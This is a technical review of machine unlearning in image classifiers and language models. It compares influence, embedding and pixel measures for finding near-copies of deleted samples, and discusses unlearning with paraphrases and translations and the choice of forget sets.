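The numbers in this example are invented. The target is the photograph p of the woman at the market stall, and the model decides whether a picture shows a market. The three candidates for deletion, all labelled "market", are another stall photographed in the same light and framing, the cropped copy p′, and the woman's stall at night. Assuming that all embeddings have the same length, that only the last layer counts and that the Hessian can be ignored, the influence formula reduces, up to a constant, to the embedding similarity multiplied by one minus the model's probability for the correct label.

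| Candidate | Pixel distance | Embedding similarity | Probability of correct label | Influence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another stall | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.060 |
| Cropped copy p′ | 0.31 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.019 |
| Same stall at night | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.264 |

Deleting only the top candidate would remove the other stall when ranking by pixels, the cropped copy when ranking by embeddings, and the night picture when ranking by influence. The cropped copy has the lowest influence because the model already classifies it almost perfectly. But it is the picture from which someone could recover the woman's face, so a low influence score does not show that a copy is safe to keep.

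### A fixed number or a threshold

After a measure s(t, x) ranks the candidates, one rule deletes the k highest-scoring samples for each target. Another deletes every sample that scores at or above a chosen threshold τ, so that s(t, x) ≥ τ. Xu and colleagues describe their selection as the top k in words, but as a threshold on SSIM in notation. The two rules can select the same set for a single target, but they differ across many targets because some parts of a data set are much more crowded than others.

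In a dense region, a fixed k can delete too few samples. If a licence text has 40 near-copies and k is 10, 30 stay in the data. A threshold catches all 40, but in a region full of ordinary, similar-looking photographs it may delete hundreds of images unrelated to the target. In a sparse region, a fixed k deletes the k nearest samples even if none of them is close, while a threshold may correctly delete nothing.

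A fixed k limits the number of neighbours deleted to k times the number of targets. The total can be smaller because targets can share neighbours. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues chose one neighbour for each of 5,000 images and got 4,575 different ones. With a threshold, the total is unknown until the search finishes. In *Zyda* (2024), a Jaccard threshold of 80% reduced a collection of 2 trillion tokens to 1.5 trillion, and a threshold of 40% reduced it to 1.3 trillion. Most documents matched at 80% looked very similar, but at 40% the search began to match documents across formats.

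The right threshold also depends on whether a missed copy or a false match does more harm. Beam's developers required a similarity of 0.95 to treat two training samples as duplicates, but only 0.80 between a training sample and an evaluation sample, where a missed copy would inflate the test results. A missed copy is similarly serious in unlearning, which favours a lower threshold, but a lower threshold also produces more false matches, each of which removes a sample that nobody asked to delete.

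Grouping matches into clusters can extend a deletion beyond the target's direct matches. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* puts two documents in the same cluster if a chain of accepted pairs connects them. If A matches B and B matches C, A and C end up in the same cluster even if they have little in common. When cleaning data, developers keep one document from each cluster, but someone who deleted the whole cluster to remove A would also delete C.

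### Tests by removal and retraining

The most direct way to test a measure is to remove the samples it ranks highest, retrain, and see how much the model changes. Koh and Liang tested theirs by removing one sample at a time. For a linear classifier of handwritten digits, the predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual changes for the 500 most influential training images.

Ilyas and colleagues tested larger removals. For each of 300 random CIFAR-10 test images, they looked for the smallest set of training images whose removal would make retrained networks misclassify the test image on average. Removing 250 or fewer training images (0.5% of the training set) was enough for about half of the test images, and removing fewer than 40 was enough for a fifth. The best alternative method, from a group that included influence scores and embedding distance, needed more than 600 removals to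 get a fifth of the test images misclassified. Retraining confirmed the datamodel estimates for over 90% of the 300 images.

They also checked whether datamodels predict the effect of removing images chosen using other measures. They removed between 10 and 1,280 training images, selected in five ways, including by nearness in embedding space. The predicted and actual changes in margin correlated at 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on the satellite photographs. This test is close to what happens in unlearning, where the deleted samples resemble one another.

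A newer method, *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), computes the influence function exactly by working backwards through every step of training. To test it, Ilyas and Engstrom repeatedly removed a random 1% of the training data, retrained the model, and compared the predicted and actual losses. The rank correlation was 0.96 on CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. On Gemma-2B, a language model, it was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. The predictions became less accurate when they removed more of the data, up to 20%.

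However, random samples are easier to remove than similar ones, because a random 1% rarely contains every copy of a photograph, whereas a search for similar samples selects such groups. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) makes the related point that scoring samples one at a time and taking the highest ignores interactions between them.

Redundant documents made two attribution methods much worse at finding the right sources in a controlled test on text. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, trained a language model on invented facts, so they knew which documents it had learned each fact from. They varied the number of differently worded documents per fact and measured what share of the right documents each method ranked at the top. When the number rose from 1 to 50, the share fell from about 90% to below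 10% for TRAK, which compares compressed gradients, and from 70% to 45% for EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian. Similarity between the model's final representations worked poorly throughout. BM25, a search-engine formula that scores shared words, did well throughout, but the invented facts contained distinctive words that made matching easy.

Yu and colleagues traced part of the failure to the flat-loss problem that also produced the zero influence scores on CIFAR-10. If the model gives the correct next token a probability q, the gradient of the usual loss contains a factor of 1 − q, which approaches zero as the model becomes confident. They removed this factor by replacing the loss with −log[q/(1 − q)]. To test the scores on a separate set of real facts, they deleted the highest-ranked documents and retrained the model. With the original loss, the largest deletion lowered accuracy on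 those facts by 8% for TRAK and 30% for EK-FAC. With the new loss, it lowered accuracy by 40% for TRAK, and by 46% for EK-FAC when they also counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document.

Other removal tests rank the methods differently. *DATE-LM* (2025) deleted the ten highest-ranked samples for each entity and retrained the model. This removed more planted false facts when attribution methods chose the samples than when simple baselines did. For image generators, *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that a method without gradients came close to a gradient-based one. After 1,000 images were removed and the model was retrained, the regenerated pictures' similarity to the originals on two data sets was 0.92 and 0.94 for the method without gradients and 0.91 and 0.93 for the gradient-based one (lower means a larger effect).

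The same method can give good or useless rankings depending on which model output it tracks. In one experiment in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026), gradient similarity scored 0.296 when computed from the margin between possible answers, but 0.095 when computed from the loss on the whole response. A random ranking scored 0.105.

For images, datamodels are the best-supported way to predict what a removal will do, while the ranking of methods for text still depends on the test. All these experiments measure changes in a model's outputs, so they do not establish which method best finds the copies someone could use to reconstruct a deleted sample.

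### What each measure costs

The table gives the approximate time needed to search CIFAR-10 for samples similar to 5,000 targets, scaled up from the published times per target or per network. The studies used different networks and hardware, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Measure | Work required | Cost for 5,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance or SSIM | Compare each target with 35,000 retained images | 175 million comparisons |
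| Embeddings | One network pass per image, then the same comparisons | 40,000 passes and 175 million comparisons |
| Representer points | Refit the last layer in 7 seconds, then 0.1 seconds per target | 8 minutes |
| Influence functions, as Yeh and colleagues timed them | 267 seconds per target | 370 hours |
| MAGIC | About 15 minutes per target | 1,250 GPU-hours |
| Datamodels | Train 300,000 networks at 17 seconds each | 1,400 GPU-hours |

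The compute needed for datamodels barely depends on the number of targets, because the same 300,000 networks serve all of them. According to Ilyas and Engstrom, TRAK and EK-FAC are 20 to 100 times slower than MAGIC for a single CIFAR-10 target, but the compute they need also stays roughly constant as targets are added.

Differences in computation matter more for text because the collections are so large. MinHash reads each document once and then compares only the candidate pairs, which made it practical for the 2 trillion tokens in *Zyda*. Training a large language model thousands of times to fit datamodels is not feasible. MAGIC needs only one model, but for each target it takes three to five times as much computation as a training run. That is enough to retrain the model without the target, and then retrain it again without the target's suspected copies to see what difference they make.

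## Does deleting the similar samples complete the removal?

Deleting the similar samples can complete the removal when they are near-copies of an image. Xu and colleagues planted altered copies of a few target images in small training sets. When they retrained without the target and its copies, they could no longer reconstruct the target. For text, they left the stored similar samples in place and unlearned newly written paraphrases of the target instead. This also lowered the scores they used to detect the target's influence, but the result is harder to interpret.

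### What remains when only the target goes

Ordinary datasets do not record which samples derive from which, so Xu and colleagues built their own. Their three image sets, based on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, have 500 images each, with 50 in every class. In each set, three images are targets, and each target has five similar samples. To make each similar sample, the researchers divided the target into blocks of two by two pixels and blacked out a random 30% of the blocks for MNIST, 10% for Fashion-MNIST and 5% for CIFAR-10.

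The researchers then retrained the networks without the targets. They could still reconstruct the Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 targets only if the copies had stayed in the data, as with the handwritten digits. They could recover an unrelated image that remained in the training set both before and after retraining, so the attack still worked on the retrained networks. The targets also remained recoverable after relabelling, and after retraining when the copies contained random noise instead of black blocks.

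For the text set, Xu and colleagues took 50 question-and-answer pairs from PKU-Alignment, a safety dataset with questions such as how to sabotage a neighbour's car. They used a version of Llama 2 to reword each pair 100 times, discarded failed attempts and kept 50 paraphrases per target. They then added 2,450 other pairs to bring the set to 5,000, half of which are paraphrases. The wording varies a lot. For example, answers about sabotaging brakes average 601 characters, with a standard deviation of about 123.

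They fine-tuned several small language models on this set and unlearned single targets with eight approximate methods. The methods combine four basic techniques with different ways of protecting retained data:

- Gradient ascent raises the loss on the target.
- NPO treats the target as an answer the model should disprefer.
- Random-answer training teaches the model unrelated answers to the target's question.
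- Task vectors subtract the change in weights that extra training on the target would cause.

On the smallest Llama model, seven of the eight methods lowered the average ROUGE score on the target's 50 paraphrases, but not to its level before fine-tuning. The eighth damaged the model so much that it lost its basic ability to answer these questions. Xu and colleagues describe the effect on similar samples as minimal, although the lower scores show that some of the forgetting spread to them. For almost every method, the targets themselves also scored higher after unlearning if their paraphrases had been in the training data. Some methods did not show this pattern on another model, OPT-1.3B, and the researchers attribute this to weak unlearning.

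The text comparison has a weakness that the image comparison lacks. A model trained on a target and 50 paraphrases is trained on the same content 51 times in each pass through the data, while the comparison model is trained on it once. The first model has probably learned the answer better before unlearning, which may partly explain its higher score afterward. This makes it harder to tell how much the paraphrases interfere with unlearning itself, though it makes no difference under the recovery standard, because someone can still get the answer.

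Another experiment by Xu and colleagues suggests that stored copies are only part of the problem. They trained models on the targets without any paraphrases, unlearned the targets, and then asked the paraphrased questions. The scores were still higher than before fine-tuning. The methods had probably suppressed the answer mainly for the original wording of the question, a problem that deleting every stored paraphrase would not fix. The researchers instead concluded that unlearning had failed to remove similar samples from the training data, but the training data in this experiment contained none.

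### Retraining without the copies

For each target image, Xu and colleagues ranked the other training images by their SSIM to the target, deleted the target with its 3, 5, 7 or 10 nearest neighbours, and retrained the model. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, reconstructions became less similar to the target as they deleted more neighbours, and at about five neighbours they no longer resembled it. On Fashion-MNIST, deleting five neighbours lowered accuracy by 0.5% compared with deleting only the target.

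Five is also the number of copies the researchers planted for each target. The experiment therefore shows, as they note, that removal succeeds once nearly all the copies are gone, but it doesn't justify choosing five for another data set.

The copies are also very close to the original. A masked MNIST copy preserves 70% of the target's blocks exactly. Because the researchers chose the masked blocks independently for each copy, the chance that a given block is missing from all five is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, so together the copies contain almost the whole picture. If a deletion removes three of them, the remaining two together preserve about 91% of the blocks. On Fashion-MNIST, a single copy preserves 90%. The result is good evidence about recompressed, cropped or partly obscured versions of one photograph, such as the cropped copy p′ in the market example. It is little evidence about a second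 photograph of the same woman, which shares hardly any exact pixels with the first.

The loss of accuracy is also specific to this design. A target and its five copies make up 12% of the 50 images in their class, but the copies contain almost nothing that the target doesn't, so a network loses little when they are deleted. Deleting seven or ten neighbours would begin to cause collateral damage, because at least two or five of them, respectively, must be images that were not made from the target. Xu and colleagues give an accuracy figure only for five. A difference of 0.5% is also small enough to come from random variation between training runs.

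A failed reconstruction shows only that an attacker with certain prior knowledge could not recover the image. Someone with better knowledge might still succeed. The attack searches for images that would explain the network's final weights, and many different sets of images can fit. *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) reports that such attacks depend heavily on prior knowledge, such as the range of valid pixel values. When the researchers shifted the training images by a secret amount, the reconstructions became much worse, although the network had trained on the same pictures.

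### The theorem behind the diagnosis

Xu and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that similar samples share their influence. They define the influence of a sample x on a model M as the mutual information I(x; M), which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Their Theorem 1 is that, for a target xᵢ and a similar sample xⱼ,

I(xⱼ; M | xᵢ) < I(xⱼ; M).

In words, the similar sample has less influence on the model if the target is already known. The proof splits the influence of xⱼ into two parts:

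I(xⱼ; M) = I(xⱼ; M | xᵢ) + I(xⱼ; xᵢ; M).

The last term is the information that the two samples share about the model. Xu and colleagues assume that it is positive because the samples are similar. But according to the equation, the term is positive exactly when the inequality holds, so their proof of the inequality is circular.

The assumption can also be false for samples that are very similar. Let xᵢ be a fair coin flip, and let xⱼ equal it nine times out of ten. Suppose the model M records only whether the two differ. Knowing xⱼ alone gives no information about M, so I(xⱼ; M) = 0. Once xᵢ is known, xⱼ determines M completely, so I(xⱼ; M | xᵢ) is about 0.47 bits, which reverses the assumed inequality.

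No real network is that simple, and it is reasonable to expect near-copies to share influence. But the support for this comes from the reconstructions rather than the theorem. The theorem also doesn't quantify the shared influence, so a developer cannot use it to work out how many neighbours to delete.

### Unlearning paraphrases instead of stored text

For language models, Xu and colleagues modified the approximate methods instead of retraining. They wanted the model to forget a region of similar texts around the target, so they added random noise to its internal representation during unlearning:

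h̃ = h + γξ, with ξ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ².

Here h is a layer's output for the target text, and γ sets the strength of the noise. Because of the noise, each training step acts on a slightly different version of the target. Noise alone worked poorly. The outcome depended heavily on γ, and the models still scored well on similar samples.

They therefore generated m paraphrases of each target and unlearned these too, with weaker noise. The combined loss for a target x is

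L = α₁ ℓ(x) + α₂ (1/m) Σ ℓ(x′) + α₃ Σₜ KL(P₀(· | z₍<t₎) ‖ P(· | z₍<t₎)),

where the first sum runs over the generated paraphrases x′, and z is a retained text.

The target term, ℓ(x), is the forgetting loss of whichever method the researchers are modifying, computed with noise in the representation. For gradient ascent, ℓ(x) = Σₜ log P̃(xₜ | x₍<t₎), the log-probability that the noisy model gives to the target's tokens. Minimising it makes the target less likely. Xu and colleagues print this term with a minus sign, as in an ordinary training loss, but minimising that version would teach the model the target. The minus sign is correct for random-answer training, where the tokens come from an unrelated answer.

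The paraphrase term averages the same loss over the generated paraphrases, which discourages the model from learning to avoid only one wording. The KL term compares the next-token probabilities of the original model, P₀, with those of the changed model, P, on retained text, so it protects what that text covers. Xu and colleagues set all three weights to 1 and set γ to 0.618 for a model with one billion parameters and 0.318 for one with three billion. One variant omits the KL term.

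After this procedure, ROUGE scores on the 50 stored paraphrases were almost the same as before fine-tuning. General language ability, including performance on common-sense questions, differed only slightly from that of the unmodified methods.

This procedure adds generated text to the forget set but deletes no stored neighbours. The generated paraphrases were never in the training data D, so the retrained reference is still A(D − T), a model whose training data includes the 50 stored paraphrases and which would presumably answer the questions well. A model that scores as if it had never been trained on the topic has therefore over-forgotten by the retraining standard, although by the recovery standard it has done what Xu and colleagues wanted. But the stored paraphrases are still on the company's servers, and a new model trained on that data would learn the content again.

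The stored paraphrases can also interfere with the unlearning procedure. If the retained text in the KL term includes them, that term rewards the model for answering as before, while the paraphrase term penalises the same answers. A developer who wants the model to forget the content would therefore have to find the stored paraphrases, at least to keep them out of the KL term.

ROUGE is a weak test of whether the content is gone. In an example from *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025), the reference answer is "The capital of France is Paris." The wrong answer "The capital of France is Marseille" scores 0.83, while the correct answer "Of France, Paris is the capital" scores 0.17. Random-answer training also teaches the model to produce unrelated words, which almost guarantees a low overlap with the true answer.

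### Do paraphrases help, or only more training?

No independent group appears to have replicated Xu and colleagues' study, but several have tested forget sets enlarged with paraphrases, with mixed results.

Adding paraphrases usually adds training steps, and the extra steps alone could explain better forgetting. Singh and colleagues controlled for this when they unlearned 100 facts about five historical topics, such as the Salem witch trials, from a three-billion-parameter Llama model. One version trained for 60 passes on the original questions. The other trained for ten passes on the originals and five paraphrases of each, so the number of question presentations was the same for both. They counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed on all 15 new rewordings, asked both alone and after three unrelated example questions. A second language model judged whether the answers were correct.

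| Method | Facts still known, no paraphrases | Facts still known, five paraphrases | Retained accuracy, no paraphrases | Retained accuracy, five paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0% | 2% | 48.8% | 46.8% |
| NPO | 3% | 6% | 14.1% | 44.8% |
| SimNPO | 29% | 32% | 45.4% | 50.4% |
| JensUn | 0% | 0% | 50.4% | 56.0% |

Before unlearning, the model knew 76% of the facts and answered 60.1% of the retained questions correctly. Paraphrases did not improve forgetting for any of these four methods. With a fifth method, RMU, the share of facts the model still knew was 19% without paraphrases and 12% with them, but the learning rate seems to have differed between the two runs. The clearest benefit was to retained knowledge, especially with NPO, but it may not come from the enlarged forget set, because Singh and colleagues also paraphrased the retained questions.

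Their stricter test does support the worry about unlearning one wording. On a benchmark about famous people, GradDiff appeared to have removed everything when they asked each question in its original form, since accuracy was 0%. When they also tried nine rewordings and added example questions, they still got 22.1% of the answers from the model.

Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) compared forget sets more directly in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*. They trained models on invented facts, such as who somebody's father is, and then made the models unlearn some of those facts using the exact training text, one new paraphrase or several. For each run, they plotted a curve showing how fast the model lost the target facts and the retained facts as unlearning grew stronger. The area under the curve is 0.5 if the model loses both at the same rate, and higher if it loses the target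 facts first.

Unlearning with several paraphrases gave a better trade-off than unlearning with a single paraphrase in 13 of 16 comparisons across models, data sets and two unlearning methods, and tied in two. Most differences were small, and the largest was 0.10. Several new paraphrases also did better than the exact training text in 12 of 16 comparisons. Generated text can therefore replace the training text when the aim is to make a fact hard to extract, at least in models that learned it recently.

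Another result from Wu and colleagues seems to contradict Xu and colleagues' diagnosis that similar samples make a fact harder to unlearn. Wu and colleagues trained some models on one description of each fact and others on three paraphrases. In 44 of 48 comparisons, later unlearning worked as well or better in the models trained on paraphrases.

The studies disagree partly because they measured removal differently. Before unlearning, the models trained on paraphrases had learned the facts better. On one Llama model, their average probability for the right answer in a new wording was 0.68, compared with 0.47 for models trained on one description. Half of the 48 comparisons divide by this starting level, so a model can lose a larger share of its knowledge than the other model and still have more left. Xu and colleagues measured only what was left. They also used 50 paraphrases per target, while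 Wu and colleagues used three.

Another possible reason is that a model trained on several wordings of a fact stores it in a form they all share. An approximate method that unlearns the fact through one wording would then weaken it for the others. A retrained model, however, learns the fact again from any paraphrase left in the data. Paraphrases in the training data could therefore make approximate unlearning easier but prevent retraining from removing the fact. Nobody has tested both methods on the same facts.

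### Rewording, reversal and translation

The kind of variation matters more than the number of paraphrases. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) built a training set from 25 facts on each of four topics, including the Challenger disaster. Each fact has a direct question, which names the event and asks for the fact, and a reverse question, which gives the fact and asks for the event. They expanded each question into ten paraphrases and five fill-in-the-blank versions. One language model wrote the variants for training and another wrote those for testing, so a model could not pass the test by learning one paraphraser's style.

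They compared this set with an earlier one on the same topic by some of the same researchers. After NPO with the earlier set, the model still revealed 96% of the Challenger facts in response to at least one test question. With the new set, the share fell to 12%. For another method, PDU, it fell from 92% to 36%, while RMU failed completely with both sets. Most of NPO's improvement came from the reverse questions, where the share fell from 92% to zero. On direct questions and indirect ones, which leave out the event's name, it fell only from 28% to 12%. The new set also had more carefully chosen retained questions, so the forget questions do not account for all of the improvement.

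Translation exposes the same weakness. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, taught models invented facts in one language, unlearned them in that language, and then tested up to 174 combinations of language and script. They measured removal as

(P_before − P_after) / (P_before − P_retrained),

where each P is the average probability of the right answer. A value of 100% matches a model trained without the facts, and a higher value means over-forgetting.

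| Method | Removal in the language used for unlearning | Average removal in other languages | Other languages with at least 90% removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97.2% | 81.8% | 30.0% |
| GradDiff | 99.7% | 110.5% | 71.1% |
| RMU | 100.2% | 63.5% | 18.0% |

These models had learned the facts in only one language, so their training data contained no translated copies. As in Xu and colleagues' test with unseen paraphrases, the gap comes from the unlearning method. Changing only the script can also produce such a gap. In one example, Skow and colleagues unlearned a fact using Hindi questions written in Latin letters. The probability of the right answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 when they asked the question in Latin letters, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when they asked it in the usual Hindi script.

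A similar problem occurs with images. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) reports that after approximate unlearning on CIFAR-10, networks still recognised more than 8% of the forgotten images when the researchers added noise too faint to see. Training on altered images may help. In *Data Augmentation Improves Machine Unlearning*, Falcao and Cordeiro (2025) applied random image transformations during unlearning and reduced the average gap to retrained models by up to 40.12%. This brings models closer to the retraining standard, but not necessarily to the recovery standard.

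### Covering the variations

Nobody can unlearn every possible rewording, so developers have to choose which ones to include. Some recent methods use a handful per sample. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) generates five paraphrases of each question and picks one at random at every step, which adds variety without adding steps. *Recover-to-Forget* (2025) discards paraphrases whose embeddings are too far from the original's, to avoid unlearning something else by mistake.

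Other methods generate the whole forget set instead of searching the training data for it. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025), a language model writes textbook-style passages about the subject to be forgotten. The generated text may miss information stored in the model being unlearned. In tests reported in *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026), unlearning became weaker as the generated set covered less of the information to be forgotten about a person or thing, while performance on neighbouring knowledge stayed fairly stable.

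Including everything has a cost. When Skow and colleagues unlearned in all languages, they did more damage to retained facts and to the models' ability to write in different languages. They therefore looked for a few languages that would cover the rest. For each pair of languages s and t, they computed a score M(s, t), which is high if the model represents a sentence in s much more like its own translation in t than like any other sentence in t. The simplest version of their method picks the set S that maximises the average, over all languages t outside S, of

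c(t) = max M(s, t), taken over the languages s in S.

Only the closest match in the set counts for each language outside it, so adding a second language that matches the same languages no better doesn't raise the total. Suppose Spanish, Portuguese and Italian have the highest individual scores because they all match other European languages well. Replacing Italian with Hindi could then raise the total, even though Hindi scores lower individually. The full method, COVER, also learns from the outcomes of earlier unlearning runs. It left 7.8% to 27.3% less of the knowledge accessible in the other languages than choosing languages uniformly did, and it could prevent more disclosure than choosing the three languages that worked best individually.

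## What happens as the deletion grows?

As a deletion grows, it usually first removes the copies that preserve a target's details, then ordinary samples, which the model needs to recognise the target's class. The target is removed more completely but the model becomes less useful, so a score that combines removal and usefulness can rise and then fall. The deletion size at which the score peaks varies widely between experiments.

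### A classifier that takes a vote

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training images and labels a picture by a vote of the five stored images closest to it. Suppose one sorts photographs into markets and railway stations, and its training data includes the photograph p of the woman at the market stall. The images closest to p are five near-copies of it, then 14 ordinary market pictures, then station pictures. The company deletes images in order of their distance from p and, after each step, has the classifier label p again.

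| Images deleted | The five voters | Label for p | Are the woman and her stall still stored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | p and four copies | Market, 5–0 | Yes |
| 1 (p itself) | Five copies | Market, 5–0 | Yes |
| 6 (p and all copies) | Five ordinary market pictures | Market, 5–0 | No |
| 17 | Three market, two station | Market, 3–2 | No |
| 18 | Two market, three station | Station, 3–2 | No |
| 20 | Five station pictures | Station, 5–0 | No |

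Deleting p alone changes nothing. The sixth deletion removes the last image of the woman, and the classifier still recognises a market. Further deletions remove nothing more of her photograph and only weaken the market class. Once only two market pictures remain in this part of the data, a new market photograph that falls there cannot get the three votes it needs, so the classifier mislabels it as well.

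The best place to stop deleting is easy to see here because the copies and the ordinary pictures form separate groups. A neural network doesn't store images that can be counted, and its training data rarely falls into such clearly separate groups.

### How many samples support one prediction

Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, searched for the smallest set of training texts whose removal would flip a prediction. They tested logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on tasks with two possible labels. They used an influence function to estimate how much removing each text would change the predicted probability. They added up the largest estimates until the total change would move the prediction across the decision threshold, then searched the resulting set for a smaller one that would also flip the prediction.

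For film reviews represented by their word counts, the search found a set of training texts to remove for 78% of the test reviews. These sets averaged 151 texts, and retraining without them almost always flipped the prediction. For many reviews, removing a few dozen texts was enough. In one case, the classifier had labelled a positive review negative, and removing a single negative training review would have corrected the label. Both reviews mentioned sex and drugs. Some confident predictions could be flipped by removing relatively few texts, so confidence did not always mean that a prediction was well supported.

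The search often failed, finding a set for only 12% of the test cases in student essays. Such a set should nearly always exist, because deleting every training text with the predicted label would normally flip the prediction, so the failures are better explained by errors in the estimates than by the absence of a set. The estimates could also be wrong when the search succeeded. For tweets represented by a neural network's embeddings, Yang and colleagues found a set for 90% of cases, but retraining flipped the prediction in only 68%.

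The number of deletions that a prediction can withstand ranges from none to several hundred, even within one data set. Ilyas and colleagues found a similar spread for neural networks on CIFAR-10. Deleting a fixed number of neighbours can therefore be harmless for one target but change the label of another.

### Choosing a forget set from examples

D'Angelo, Gullo and Stilo (2025), in *The forget-set identification problem*, studied much larger deletions. They start from the problem that people who request a deletion usually cannot see the training data. A person can supply photographs of herself, and an artist can supply paintings, but the model's owner has to work out which training samples correspond to them.

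The owner has a set of unwanted examples, which represent what the model should unlearn, and a set of wanted examples, on which it should behave as before. Neither has to come from the training data. Let M(z) be the original model's output for an example z, and M_F(z) the output after retraining without the forget set F. The task is to choose the F that

maximises the similarity of M_F and M on the wanted examples,

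subject to |M_F(u) − M(u)| ≥ τ for every unwanted example u.

For a classifier, the condition means that the label of every unwanted example must change.

D’Angelo and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can solve every case of it unless P = NP. Their proof uses the knapsack problem, in which someone picks items with the highest total value without exceeding a weight limit C. They treat each item as a training sample, and deleting a sample corresponds to packing the item. They then define an artificial model whose output changes by

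(weight of all items) + C − (weight of the deleted items),

and set τ to the weight of all items. The change reaches τ exactly when the deleted items weigh no more than C. If the similarity score is the total value of the deleted items, the best forget set is also the best way to pack the knapsack.

No real training procedure behaves like this, and the researchers call the construction simplistic. It proves that the general problem is hard in the worst case. In practice, the search is difficult because checking any candidate set requires retraining the model, and even 100 training samples have about 10³⁰ subsets.

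### The integer program

To avoid retraining for every candidate, D’Angelo and colleagues replace the actual change in a prediction with an estimate. They compute a(x, z), the impact of each training sample x on the prediction for z, using representer points. A variable bₓ is 1 if x goes into the forget set and 0 if it stays. A standard solver then finds the values that

minimise Σₓ Σ_w bₓ a(x, w),

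subject to Σₓ bₓ a(x, u) ≥ τ for every unwanted example u,

where w runs over the wanted examples. In words, the deleted samples together must have had enough impact on each unwanted example and as little as possible on the wanted ones. Here τ is a threshold on estimated impact, and the researchers tune it.

An invented case shows how this differs from taking the most influential samples. Suppose τ is 10 and there is one unwanted example and one wanted example.

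| Training sample | Impact on the unwanted example | Impact on the wanted example |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 1 |

The program picks samples A and C, whose combined impact on the unwanted example is exactly 10, with a total penalty of 2. A and B are the two samples with the most impact, at 11 combined, but their total penalty is 5.

The program doesn't penalise large forget sets. Impacts can be negative, so adding a sample with a negative total impact on the wanted examples to the forget set lowers the sum. The solver may therefore delete samples that have little to do with the request. D'Angelo and colleagues note that a size limit would be easy to add, but they did not test one.

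### Results on CIFAR-10

In their clearest test, the 1,000 unwanted images came from one class of CIFAR-10 and the 1,000 wanted images from the other nine. They ran it ten times with different classes, and each time retrained a network from scratch without the chosen forget set. Since they kept a fifth of the 60,000 images for testing, at most 48,000 were available for training. They compared the program with four simpler rules:

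- Nearest neighbours deletes the k training images closest in pixel values to each unwanted image.
- Top-k union deletes the k training images with the most impact on each unwanted image.
- Top-k difference starts from the same union but spares any image that is among the top k for a wanted image.
- Impact disparity deletes every training image whose total impact on the unwanted images exceeds its total impact on the wanted ones.

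They tried values of k from 5 to 30,000. The table gives their averages after tuning.

| Rule | Images deleted | Unwanted predictions changed | Wanted predictions kept | Test accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 36,815 | 55.4% | 65.7% | 0.191 |
| Top-k union | 10,205 | 34.5% | 93.2% | 0.018 |
| Top-k difference | 613 | 5.5% | 99.6% | 0.001 |
| Impact disparity | 24,278 | 52.2% | 78.8% | 0.122 |
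| Integer program | 19,266 | 99.9% | 96.5% | 0.077 |

The nearest-neighbour method deleted about three quarters of the training data, yet almost half of the unwanted predictions stayed the same and a third of the wanted ones changed. The integer program deleted about half as many images and did better on every measure.

The comparison omits an even simpler rule, which is to delete the whole class. Each class has about 4,800 training images, and a network that never trained on a class cannot output its label. Deleting the class would therefore have changed essentially all the unwanted predictions with a quarter of the deletions. The 0.077 loss of accuracy is also close to what a model would lose if it could no longer recognise one of ten equally common classes, so much of the loss may be a direct result of the request.

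The program did less well when the wanted images included some from the unwanted class. After deleting 10,297 images, it changed 69.5% of the predictions for unwanted images and kept 91.0% of those for wanted images. This case is closer to an ordinary deletion request, where the model should forget some images of a class and still recognise the others.

Top-k difference chose a smaller forget set than D'Angelo and colleagues' method in all 12 of their comparisons, which cover four data sets and three ways of choosing the examples, although they describe their method as among those that find the smallest sets. In seven of the 12, at least one other rule also chose a smaller set than their method. When they repeated the one-class test on CIFAR-100, top-k union deleted 5,099 images and lost 0.014 in accuracy, while their method deleted 17,024 and lost 0.152. Their method changed more of the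 unwanted predictions, 94.3% compared with 86.7%.

### Parts that move one way and a score that turns back

With nearest neighbours and top-k union, the forget set can never shrink as k grows, because the set for a larger k contains the set for a smaller one. On all three CIFAR data sets, D'Angelo and colleagues found that the share of unwanted predictions that changed tended to rise with k, while the share of wanted predictions that stayed the same and the test accuracy fell.

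These other trends are not guaranteed. In the voting example, p gets the label "station" after 18 deletions. If the company went on to delete the nearby station pictures, it might reach another group of market pictures, and the label would change back.

Top-k difference does not follow the pattern. Its forget set is small at first because k is small. At very large k, every training image is among the top k for some wanted example, so the rule deletes nothing. The model then keeps both its wanted and unwanted predictions.

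To summarise each result in one number, the researchers use a harmonic mean,

H = 3 / [1/(unwanted changed) + 1/(wanted kept) + 1/(1 − accuracy lost)].

The printed formula for H uses the accuracy lost in its last term, but the reported results fit only if that term uses the accuracy kept. H is close to zero whenever any of its three parts is. With nearest neighbours or top-k union, a very small k changes few unwanted predictions and a very large k ruins the rest of the model, so H is low when k is very small or very large and higher in between.

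The formula also means that almost any deletion improves H at the start, even if it does a lot of damage, while very few do near the end. Raising the share of changed unwanted predictions from 10% to 20% lowers the first term by 5. That would outweigh a fall in the share of wanted predictions kept from 90% to 20%, which raises the second term by only 3.9. Raising the share of changed unwanted predictions from 80% to 90% lowers the first term by just 0.14.

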